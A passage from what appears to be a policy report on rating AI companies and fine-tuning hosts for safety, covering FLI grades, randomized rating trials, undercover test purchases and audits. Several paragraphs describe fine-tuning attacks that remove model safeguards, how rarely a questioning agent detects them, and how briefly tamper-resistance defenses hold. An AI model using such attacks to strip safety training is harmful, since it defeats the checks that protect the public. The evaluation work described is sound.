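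The Future of Life Institute's own findings for July 2026 are mixed. Five companies had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but the institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain dangers. All four were among the highest-graded companies and had already been graded several times. The ratings may still have slowed the weakening of these pledges, but the published grades cannot show whether they did.

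Raters of fine-tuning hosts could test whether public ratings improve safeguards by recording every host's practices, publishing ratings for a randomly chosen half, and checking all the hosts again a year later. If the rated hosts improved more than the others, the rating would be the most likely cause. With about ten hosts, the test could detect only a large effect. The unrated hosts might also improve because they expect to be rated later, which would benefit the public but make the effect harder to measure.

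### What outsiders can check

The Future of Life Institute calls its inability to verify companies' claims a significant limitation, given the stakes. Özcan and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no one could verify whether companies had implemented their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. A rating of hosts based on their published documents would have the same weakness.

A rater could confirm that a host runs a safety check by buying a fine-tuning job, even if the purchase couldn't explain the tuned model's results. Researchers who paid to tune GPT-4o mini found a safety evaluation recorded in the job's log, and their results suggested that OpenAI had built in some safeguards. But OpenAI did not disclose the training method or any further protections it applied, so the researchers concluded that they could say little about how fine-tuning itself had affected safety.

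A rater acting as a customer could write the training file and would then know what to look for in the tuned model, unlike someone who finds a suspicious model online. In the study by Egler and colleagues, the agent caught only 1.4% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate when it could question the models but not read the training file.

The main practical problem with testing a host is that uploading harmful files would probably violate its rules. If the rater asked for permission first, the host could give the test account special treatment. A reasonable compromise would be for hosts to agree in advance to a year of testing without learning which accounts or dates the rater will use. The rater could publish any host's refusal in the rating.

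Claims about open-weight models are easier to check because outsiders can run their own tests. Hossain and colleagues could test their 21 models without any developer's cooperation. Independent tests matter here because papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses last only several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Until the weights are published, outsiders depend on the developer as much as they do with a closed model. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it promised the weights by November 4. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until then.

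A customer's tests cannot show how a host treats other customers, such as how many accounts it closes or whether anyone reads the alerts from its classifiers. To find out, an auditor would have to see the host's internal records under a confidentiality agreement, and the rater would need to know who pays the auditor. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey already asks companies about the financial, governance and commercial ties of the outside experts who test their models. OpenAI answered that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

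An undercover test and an inspection of records would together settle most doubts about a host's claims. If a host reported that it rejects 90% of harmful files, the rater could measure the share of its own harmful test files that the host rejected, and the auditor could estimate the rejection rate from a random sample of real jobs. A large gap between the three figures would show that the host's claim was wrong or that the test files did not resemble what customers upload.
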